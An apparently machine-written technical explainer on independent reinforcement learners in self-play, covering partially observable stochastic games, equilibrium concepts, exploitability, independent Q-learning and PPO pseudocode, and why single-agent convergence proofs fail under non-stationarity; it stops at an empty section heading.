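# Self-play with independent reinforcement learners in partially observable stochastic games

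## What is a partially observable stochastic game, and what counts as solving one?

Self-play with independent reinforcement learners is the simplest way to train several agents that share an environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers designed most reinforcement learning algorithms for a single agent. To train several, one can give each agent its own copy of the algorithm and let all the copies learn at once, each treating the others as part of its environment. This is called self-play because each agent practises with learners of its own kind. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents trained by various forms of self-play have surpassed human experts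 at Go, chess, poker and video games.

A single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to maximise its own reward, and often comes with a proof that it will. In self-play, several agents learn at once, so that proof no longer applies. Maximising reward also stops being a well-defined goal, because what one agent can earn depends on what the others do. Any claim that self-play works or fails therefore needs an exact model of the situation and a definition of a solution. The usual model is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which extends the single-agent model to several agents.

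### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$, then the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and the agent receives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards $r^0 + \gamma r^1 + \gamma^2 r^2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward.

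The best attainable values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a three-cell corridor as a small example. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the middle cell, the value of stepping right satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82$, or about 0.98. The same method gives about 0.86 for the left-hand cell.

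The optimal policy here always steps right and never randomizes. Every finite MDP has at least one such deterministic optimal policy. The expected return from choosing randomly among actions is a weighted average of their individual expected returns, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Picking a best action in each state is therefore optimal.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state. It receives an observation that depends on the state, perhaps noisily, and must choose actions using its history, the sequence of its past observations and actions. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85 per cent of the time. After one reading of "left", the agent should assign probability 0.85 to the left room, and after a second, about 0.97. This probability distribution over states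 is called the belief, and it retains everything in the history that matters for acting well. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and an agent that remembers its history again has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

### Several agents

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, set out the model for many agents. Lightly adapted to the notation above, a POSG consists of

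- a set of agents $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$;
- a set of states $S$ and a starting distribution $\mu$;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent, which together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depend on the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability $O(o \mid a, s')$ that the agents receive the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ leads to state $s'$;
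- a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent.

At every step, all agents act simultaneously, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. Agent $i$'s history after $t$ steps is $h_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, \dots, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t)$. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ assigns action probabilities to each history, and the joint policy is $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Agent $i$'s expected return when everyone follows $\pi$ is $U_i(\pi)$. The standard assumption, according to Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that an agent does not know the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities or even its own reward function, and learns about them only by acting.

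In a POMDP, an agent can choose its actions using only its belief, a probability distribution over states of the world. This is not enough when there are other agents, because to predict what happens next, the agent must also predict their actions, which depend on histories it has not seen.

Most models in the field are special cases of POSGs. A POSG with a single agent is a POMDP. If every agent sees the full state and everyone's last actions, the POSG is a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. If all agents have the same reward function, it is a decentralised POMDP, the usual model of teamwork. If there are two agents and $R_2 = -R_1$, it is a two-player zero-sum game, the usual model of head-to-head competition. Games in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict are called mixed-motive games.

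Hidden information can change the best strategy even when agents share the same goal. In Garrido-Merchán's one-step example, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the penalty for entering different doors is 2, their best strategy is to follow the hints, which gives an average score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the hints averages −0.4, so they do better to ignore the hints and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A planner who saw both hints could average 6 with either penalty.

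Game theorists usually describe such situations as extensive-form games, which are trees of moves in which an "information set" groups the positions that a player cannot tell apart. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues showed that unrolling a slightly modified POSG through time produces such a tree. They also showed that every extensive-form game with perfect recall (no player forgets what it saw or did) can be produced this way, provided its moves can be assigned times that are consistent for all players.

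### What counts as a solution

Telling agent $i$ in a POSG to maximise its return does not fully specify its objective, as it would for a single agent, because $U_i(\pi)$ depends on the whole joint policy. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) gave an early demonstration with a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy against another learner using Q-learning, a single-agent algorithm that estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The policy won 99.5 per cent of its games against a random player and 76.3 per cent against a hand-written one. He then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of about 1,200 games against that challenger. A second policy, trained with an algorithm that optimises for the worst-case opponent, won only 53.7 per cent of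 its games against the hand-written player but 37.5 per cent against its own challenger, so which policy is better depends on the opponent.

Once the other policies are fixed, the question does have an answer. The others are then just a part of the environment that behaves according to set probabilities, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the others' histories. A policy that earns the most possible in it is a best response:

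$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Independent learning rests on this reduction, which is exact while the others stand still.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Every POSG of finite length has at least one, because one can in principle write the game as a table of complete plans and their payoffs, and Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of that form has an equilibrium. Finding one can take a lot of computation. The concept works especially well in two-player zero-sum games, where each player's return is the same in every equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy secures the best return a player can guarantee against any opponent.

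Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard in other games. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 10 if they match and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to toss a coin, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone, yet they earn only 5 on average. Shared-reward games have a better standard, the joint policy with the highest common return. Every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, but other equilibria can earn much less. Mixed-motive games lack that standard, since the equilibrium one agent prefers may be the one another agent likes least.

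A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser concept that doesn't require agents to randomise independently. A device draws a joint policy from a known distribution and gives each agent its part, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy of its own instead. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each earns 6; if only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7; if neither swerves, both earn 0. If the device chooses "both swerve", "only the first swerves" and "only the second swerves" with probability one third each, drivers who follow it earn 5 on average. A driver who instead commits to either action faces an opponent who swerves two thirds of the time, and earns about 4.67 on average.

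Coarse correlated equilibrium matters here because many learning rules reach one even when they fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, but it is a weak condition. In rock-paper-scissors, it is satisfied if a device picks a sign uniformly at random and tells both players to throw it. Both players earn 0, and a player who committed beforehand to rock would also earn 0 on average. But a player told to throw rock knows that the other is about to throw rock too, and would win every time by switching to paper.

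### Measuring the distance: exploitability

Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off a joint policy is. For two-player zero-sum games the usual one is exploitability. Writing $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's expected return, which is also player 2's expected loss, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

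$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

Adding and subtracting $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ in the numerator shows that exploitability is the average of what player 1 could gain by switching to a best response and what player 2 could gain by doing the same. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is also the average amount a worst-case opponent would win per game if it played each side half the time.

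We can also average the gains in games that are not zero-sum, but a small average then doesn't guarantee that returns are close to their equilibrium values. Albrecht and colleagues give a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each agent a return of 100. In another outcome, each agent gets 1, and one agent could gain 1 by switching while the other could gain nothing. The average gain there is 0.5, although each agent gets 99 less than at the equilibrium. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because a player's worst-case return falls short of the equilibrium value by at most twice the exploitability.

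Matching pennies is the smallest game that illustrates all of this. Player 1 lays a coin under a cup, heads or tails up. Player 2 then lays down its own coin without seeing player 1's. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the faces match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. As a POSG, the game has a starting state, one state for each way the hidden coin can lie, and an end state. While one player moves, the other has only a dummy action. The observation function gives player 2 the same blank signal whether the hidden coin shows heads or tails, so player 2's history is identical in both cases and its policy is a single number, the probability $q$ of playing heads. The game is therefore equivalent to one in which both players move at once.

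If player 1 plays heads with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$J = (2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

Suppose $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$. Because player 2 is balanced, player 1 earns 0 with any policy, so its possible gain is 0. Player 2 could win 60 per cent of the time and lose 40 per cent by always playing tails, a gain of 0.2. Exploitability is therefore $(0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1$. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always throw rock, each could gain a full point by switching to paper. Their exploitability is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, the maximum for that game.

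### Why an optimal policy may have to be random

In matching pennies, if player 1 plays heads with probability $p$, its return against the worst opponent is $-|2p - 1|$. This is −1 if it always plays heads or always plays tails, −0.2 at $p = 0.6$, and 0 only at $p = 0.5$. For a single agent, return is a linear function of the probability of an action, so it reaches its maximum when that probability is 0 or 1. The worst-case return over opponents is the minimum of several such functions, which can peak at a probability in between.

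If player 2 can see the coin and the rest of the POSG stays the same, player 2's history differs between the two states. It can then always lay down the opposite face, and player 1 loses 1 whatever it does. Both players again have deterministic optimal policies, as in backgammon or noughts and crosses. Hiding the coin under the cup gains player 1 one point per game, but only if player 1 is unpredictable, since an opponent who can predict its choice doesn't need to see the coin. Littman attributes the need for randomness to uncertainty about the opponent's current move and the danger of being "second guessed".

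Hidden information alone does not make randomising necessary. An agent that remembers its history never needs to randomise when it is alone in a POMDP or playing a best response to fixed policies. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, player 1 could switch to always playing heads without lowering its expected payoff, as long as player 2 kept the same policy. Player 1 randomises only so that player 2 cannot exploit it.

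An agent may also need to randomise because its memory is limited. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, define policies on the current observation alone, and then even a single agent may need to randomise. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent finding its way along a corridor where two cells look alike, which can get stuck if it always takes the same action in both.

The choice of algorithm matters because a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated return cannot represent the solution of matching pennies, however long it trains. A learner that adjusts action probabilities directly can represent the solution, though it may not find it.

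## How are copies of a single-agent learner trained together?

Training several independent learners requires only small changes to single-agent code. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, adds it to its history, picks an action and stores the reward that follows. After some play, each agent updates on what it has stored, just as it would if it were alone.

Almost any single-agent algorithm fits this scheme. Most of the literature uses either Q-learning or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly.

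### What "self-play" means

In its narrowest sense, self-play means that one policy plays every side, so any change to the policy changes every agent in the game. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) calls this "naive" self-play. It is also the oldest kind, and two early examples come from checkers and backgammon, which don't require a player to randomise. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s used one evaluation function for both sides. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used one neural network to play both sides of backgammon. It reached expert level and surpassed Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' moves.

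Other authors use "self-play" for separate learners that run the same algorithm at the same time. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. This counts as self-play because all players agree on the algorithm in advance. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes "self-play via independent reinforcement learning", in which each player runs its own single-agent method to improve against the other's last strategy.

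Theory papers can use "self-play" in other senses. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) treats it as a test of whether an algorithm does well when playing with copies of itself, as opposed to unknown opponents. In work such as *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), one algorithm controls both players and can use what both have seen and done. A guarantee proved for that setting doesn't necessarily hold for agents that learn separately.

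Here, self-play means training in which the other players are copies of the learner, or learners of the same kind trained at the same time. A single algorithm that plans for all players from their joint data is not an independent learner.

### Independent Q-learning

Ming Tan used independent Q-learners in 1993, and Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier gave the approach its name in 1998, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026). Each agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$ and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the deep version, a neural network produces the estimates:

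```
for each agent i:
    create a network Q_i, a frozen copy Q_i_target and an empty buffer D_i
repeat:
    start an episode; each agent i sets h_i to its first observation
    until the episode ends:
        each agent i picks a_i: usually the action with the highest
            Q_i(h_i, a), sometimes a random one
        the environment carries out (a_1, ..., a_n)
        each agent i receives its reward r_i and next observation o_i
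            sets h_i' = (h_i, a_i, o_i)
            stores (h_i, a_i, r_i, h_i') in D_i
            replaces h_i with h_i'
    each agent i draws a random batch from D_i
        computes y = r_i + γ · max over a' of Q_i_target(h_i', a')
            (y = r_i if the episode ended there)
        changes Q_i to reduce (y − Q_i(h_i, a_i))²
    now and then, each agent i copies Q_i into Q_i_target
```

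Each agent updates its estimates without reference to the other player. Its target $y$ is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, by its own estimates. Computing that value from a frozen copy of the network keeps the target from changing with every update. Suppose a game ends with +1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2, and that their estimates for their last actions were 0.2 and −0.1. The targets are then the final rewards, 1 and −1. If the agents use tables instead of networks and move each estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the new estimates are 0.28 and −0.19.

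Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two independent deep Q-networks to play the video game Pong, one for each paddle. They kept DeepMind's single-player architecture and settings, and changed the code mainly to pass two actions and two rewards. They ran two experiments that differed only in the reward. When the scorer got +1 and the other player −1, the agents learned to return the ball and to serve quickly. When both got −1 for every lost ball, they learned to keep long rallies going and to delay serving, since play could only bring them negative rewards.

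### Independent PPO

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name independent PPO (IPPO), but people had already used PPO for self-play. For example, in *Application of Self-Play Reinforcement Learning to a Four-Player Game of Imperfect Information* (2018), four copies of the current network played a card game against each other. They played about three million games in two days on one PC, using PPO settings taken from other tasks.

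Each IPPO agent has a policy $\pi_i$, which chooses its actions, and a critic $V_i$, a second network that predicts the agent's return from its history. The prediction is a baseline for measuring whether the agent did better or worse than expected.

```
for each agent i: create a policy π_i and a critic V_i
repeat:
    for each agent i: save a frozen copy π_i_old
    play a batch of episodes in which each agent i
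        samples a_i from π_i_old(· | h_i)
        stores its own h_i, a_i and r_i
    for each agent i:
        for each stored step t:
            δ_t = r_t + γ V_i(h_{t+1}) − V_i(h_t)
            A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + ...
        make several passes over the batch:
            change π_i to raise the clipped objective
            change V_i to bring its predictions closer to the returns
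```

The pseudocode lists the agents one after another, but they all learn from games played with the old policies, so the updates are in effect simultaneous.

$A_t$ estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour at that point. The formula comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). Each $\delta_t$ measures how much one step changed the agent's expected return, as estimated by its critic, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. Suppose player 1's critic predicted a return of 0.1 before its second-to-last action and 0.2 before its last one, and player 1 then won and received 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the two $\delta$ values are 0.1 and 0.8. The advantage of the earlier action is 0.1 if $\lambda = 0$, 0.9 if $\lambda = 1$,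 and 0.86 if $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives estimates with little noise, but they are wrong whenever the critic is wrong. Setting $\lambda = 1$ compares the critic's prediction with the actual result, which is right on average but very noisy, because every action gets credit or blame for everything that happens after it. This matters a lot in long games with a single reward at the end. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) models one such game, the strategy game Generals.io, as a two-player POSG. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1 after an average of about 730 turns.

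The agent then changes its policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Let $\rho_i^t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The clipped objective is

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^t A_i^t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i^t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i^t\big)\Big],$$

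where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$. Most implementations also add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out. Straka and colleagues included one because a learner that is its own opponent keeps changing what it trains against, and can collapse early onto a narrow strategy.

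### One update in numbers

In the earlier game that player 1 wins, player 1's critic predicted 0.2 and player 2's predicted −0.1 just before the last actions. The predictions don't sum to zero, although the game is zero-sum, because each critic is imperfect and uses only one player's history. The game ends after these actions, so each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, which gives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for player 1 and $-1 - (-0.1) = -0.9$ for player 2.

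At the start of the update, the old and new policies are the same, so both ratios are 1. The ratios change as the agents make several passes over the data. The table shows each player's objective for its last action if the ratio has reached 1.3 or 0.7.

| Player | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective (the smaller) | Remaining push on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (advantage 0.8) | 1.3 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | none |
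| 1 (advantage 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | make the action more likely |
| 2 (advantage −0.9) | 1.3 | −1.17 | −1.08 | −1.17 | make the action less likely |
| 2 (advantage −0.9) | 0.7 | −0.63 | −0.72 | −0.72 | none |

Player 1's action turned out well, so the update makes it more likely, but the incentive to do so ends when the ratio reaches 1.2. If the old policy chose the action half the time, that limit is a probability of 0.6. At a ratio of 1.3, the objective is $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, and raising the ratio further does not increase it. Player 2's action turned out badly, and the incentive to make it less likely ends when the ratio falls to 0.8. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other histories. The minimum there is the unclipped term, so the objective still pushes the policy back. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*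 (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the minimum so that a change in the ratio is ignored only when it would improve the objective.

Clipping limits policy changes only loosely, because one network serves all histories and an update for one history can push the policy for another past the boundary. It still makes a large difference. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' single-agent version averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. Having several learners is another reason to take small steps, because the other agents are updating too and the batch reflects how they used to play. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping helps IPPO cope with this.

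### One network or several

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), every agent has its own policy and critic networks. More often, several agents share the parameters of a single network, which takes each agent's own history as input and outputs that agent's action probabilities. One game then yields training data from every player. Straka and colleagues trained this way, with the same network on both sides of every game.

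Sharing one network can fail when agents need to act differently on identical observations. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained shared networks on Pong, where both players read the same 128 bytes of the console's memory. A shared network would have to give both paddles the same action probabilities, so they added a label to each observation, a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the agent's number. The label made no difference in a cooperative version of Space Invaders, where both players have the same job.

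Matching pennies is a severe example of this problem. Suppose both players see the same blank observation and share a network whose input doesn't identify the player, so both play heads with probability $p$. Player 1 wins when the coins match. Player 1's data push $p$ up at a rate of $2(2p-1)$, and player 2's data push it down at the same rate. The updates cancel on average for every value of $p$, so a network that starts by playing heads 90 per cent of the time has no tendency to move towards the solution at 50 per cent.

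A label solves this but has drawbacks. It ties the policy to a fixed number of agents, so one trained on a small railway network cannot run on a larger one, as *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) points out. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the label only contributes a fixed term to the network's first layer, which limits how differently the agents can behave. A compromise is to share a network only among similar agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), a separate model learns a code for each agent by predicting the agent's next observation and reward from its identity, and agents with similar codes share a network.

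Sharing a policy between agents tends to help most early in training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate policies for two language-model agents, one that searches for information and one that writes the answer. The shared policy performed slightly better at first, but separate policies overtook it as the roles became more specialised, and their lead kept growing.

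### How an agent remembers

An agent's history gets longer with every step, so a practical agent needs a way to compress it. A recurrent network keeps a summary that it updates with each new observation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues instead gave the network the last few observations together, which is simpler but loses anything older. Straka and colleagues designed part of the memory by hand. Their network receives the location of the enemy base once the agent has seen it. It also receives the last 512 values of the opponent's army size and territory, which a public scoreboard shows.

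Memory matters most when an agent has to work out something that only another agent knows. Lee and colleagues tested a task in which two agents must each reach a landmark known only to the other, so they have to communicate. Independent deep Q-learning did far better with a recurrent network than without one, and the recurrent version matched algorithms designed for several agents. On Space Invaders, where little is hidden, the recurrent version did worse than the non-recurrent one.

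### When to update, and against whom

By default, all agents update simultaneously, because each then learns from every game. An alternative is to freeze all agents but one, train that one for a while, and then switch. Single-agent theory then applies until the next switch. Schmid considers the extreme case in which each player trains all the way to a best response before the other takes its turn. If the policies stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, but they may never stop. A middle way, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls two-timescale learning, is to update both players at once but take much smaller steps for one, so that its opponent faces a nearly fixed policy.

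A learner can also face older policies instead of the newest ones. Hernandez and colleagues describe all such schemes with a pool of saved policies, a rule for picking opponents from it before each episode, and a rule for deciding afterwards whether to add the current policy or discard old ones. Naive self-play keeps only the newest policy. A common alternative saves a copy at intervals and picks opponents from the copies at random, so that the learner has to keep beating strategies it has already overcome. Any fixed set of old opponents again gives the learner a single-agent problem, but that problem changes as the pool grows. Some of the largest game-playing systems used pools, including OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which played a fifth of its training games against earlier versions of itself.

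Straka and colleagues trained only against the newest policy, but kept a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates and used that average for real matches. They suggest the averaged network retains responses to opponents that the newest policy no longer faces.

### Fresh or stored experience

IPPO discards its data after each update, whereas Q-learning normally keeps old experience in a replay buffer and samples from it many times. Reusing experience makes learning more stable and reduces the number of games needed. When several agents learn at once, however, their old experience was collected against policies their opponents no longer use. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) identified this as a major obstacle to deep independent Q-learning.

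In matching pennies, suppose player 2 played heads 90 per cent of the time while player 1 was filling its buffer, but now plays heads 30 per cent of the time. In the buffer's data, playing heads earns player 1 an average of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Playing heads now earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so player 1 is learning the wrong action even though its records are accurate.

One remedy from Foerster and colleagues weights each stored step by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the step was stored. Here, a step in which player 2 played heads gets a weight of $0.3/0.9$, or one third, and a step in which it played tails gets $0.7/0.1 = 7$. The weighted average is $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.1 \times 7 = -0.4$, which is correct. But a few rare steps dominate the estimate, which makes it noisy. The correction is only approximate when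 there is hidden information. It also requires access to the other agents' policies, which a fully independent learner doesn't have.

Their other remedy is to add a "fingerprint" to each observation, such as the number of training updates so far, so the network can learn how the value of an action changed as the other agents learned. A cruder option is to keep the replay buffer short, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends, but this loses some of the stability and efficiency that replay offers.

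### What the critic can see

Agents need their critics only during training, so a critic can use information that its agent will never have in play. A centralised critic estimates value using such information, for example the full state or the other agents' observations. Each agent's policy still depends only on that agent's own history, so the agents can play separately once training ends. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. PPO with a centralised critic is called MAPPO (multi-agent PPO).

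Suppose that in matching pennies player 1's hidden coin is equally likely to show either face, and player 2 plays heads 70 per cent of the time. Player 2's own critic, which doesn't observe the coin, predicts a return of 0. A centralised critic that observes the coin showing heads predicts $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. If player 2 then plays tails and wins, the advantage is 1 with its own critic and 1.4 with the centralised one. If it plays heads and loses, the advantages are −1 and −0.6. The choice of critic changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction, since a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action cannot change that direction.

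A centralised critic departs from independent learning because each agent's update then depends on data the agent could not have collected by itself. Parameter sharing departs less from it. Agents still pool their data during training, but each agent's critic takes only that agent's observations as input. IPPO, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran it, is independent in this looser sense, since its agents share both their policy and critic networks.

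Giving a critic more information can make it worse. The full state is larger than any one agent's view and can contain much that is irrelevant to that agent. Tan found in 1993 that extra sensory information could interfere with learning, and on several hard StarCraft maps, IPPO's local critics did better than critics that saw the full state.

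## Why do single-agent convergence proofs fail when every agent learns?

Single-agent convergence proofs assume that the rules linking actions to results stay the same while the agent learns. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) gives this assumption as the reason the classical theory does not suit multi-agent learning. In self-play, the rules each agent faces include the other agents' behaviour, which changes with every update. Researchers call this change in an agent's effective environment non-stationarity.

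### The environment one learner faces

While the others' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state $s$ and the other agents' histories $h_{-i}$. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, the probability of the next hidden state and of its own next observation is

$$P_i(s', h_{-i}', o_i' \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; O(o' \mid a, s').$$

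Here $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})$ is the product of the others' action probabilities, and $h_{-i}'$ is $h_{-i}$ with their latest actions and observations added. The expected reward is

$$r_i(s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, R_i(s, a, s').$$

$T$, $O$ and $R_i$ are fixed, so the other agents' learning affects agent $i$'s problem only through $\pi_{-i}$. In matching pennies, for example, player 1's expected reward for playing heads is $2q - 1$, where $q$ is player 2's probability of heads. Player 1 has a simple single-agent problem if $q$ is constant, but if player 2 is also learning, this expected reward changes as $q$ changes.

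### What the proofs need

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the optimal values in a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. Each update partially applies one fixed operation, the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, with some noise. Applying that operation to any two tables of values shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeating it converges to the same table from any starting point. When $\pi_{-i}$ changes, $P_i$ and $r_i$ change too, and so does the table the operation converges to, which means the agent is averaging steps towards many different targets.

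Shrinking the step sizes, as the theorem requires, then does harm. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies estimates the value of heads as the plain average of its results, which meets the theorem's conditions. After 1,000 plays of heads against an opponent with $q = 0.9$, the estimate is about 0.8. If the opponent then switches to $q = 0.3$, heads is worth −0.4, but the average stays positive for another 2,000 plays of heads. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate turns negative after about 11 plays, but it keeps fluctuating around −0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, even if the opponent stays at $q = 0.3$.

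Policy gradient methods rest on a different result, the policy improvement theorem. If an agent changes its policy to favour actions that have higher values under its current policy, its return cannot fall. The values in question assume fixed opponents. If the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, agent $i$'s return changes by

$$\big[U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big] + \big[U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}') - U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\big].$$

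The theorem guarantees that the first bracket is non-negative but does not cover the second, which is the effect of the other agents' updates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines non-stationarity through this effect, in which an agent's return can change even while its own policy stays the same.

In the earlier game where two agents earn 10 for choosing the same letter, suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. Each would gain 10 by switching alone, so both switch, and they still mismatch. The first bracket is 10 and the second is −10. Each agent's switch was correct given the other's old choice, but they can keep switching this way forever.

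Smaller steps prevent this in the letter game but not in every game, because the two brackets shrink at the same rate. If the agents share a reward, a small step that helps one agent helps them all, so the second bracket is also positive or zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, any gain for the opponent is an equal loss for the agent, so the second bracket is negative or zero and can cancel the first.

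### Why old data mislead

Single-agent Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data that a different policy collected (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). This works because the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, so a stored step remains a fair sample of what the action does, however the agent chose it.

With several agents, a stored step $(h_i, a_i, r_i, h_i')$ is a sample from $P_i$ under the others' policies at the time, which is why player 1 learned the wrong action from the replay buffer in the earlier matching pennies example. The harm comes from the others' outdated policies, not the agent's own. Lin and colleagues call this policy drift. A buffer filled over a long stretch of training mixes samples from many past environments, so the agent may learn to play against a blend of old opponents that resembles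 none of the current ones.

### Hidden information adds a second effect

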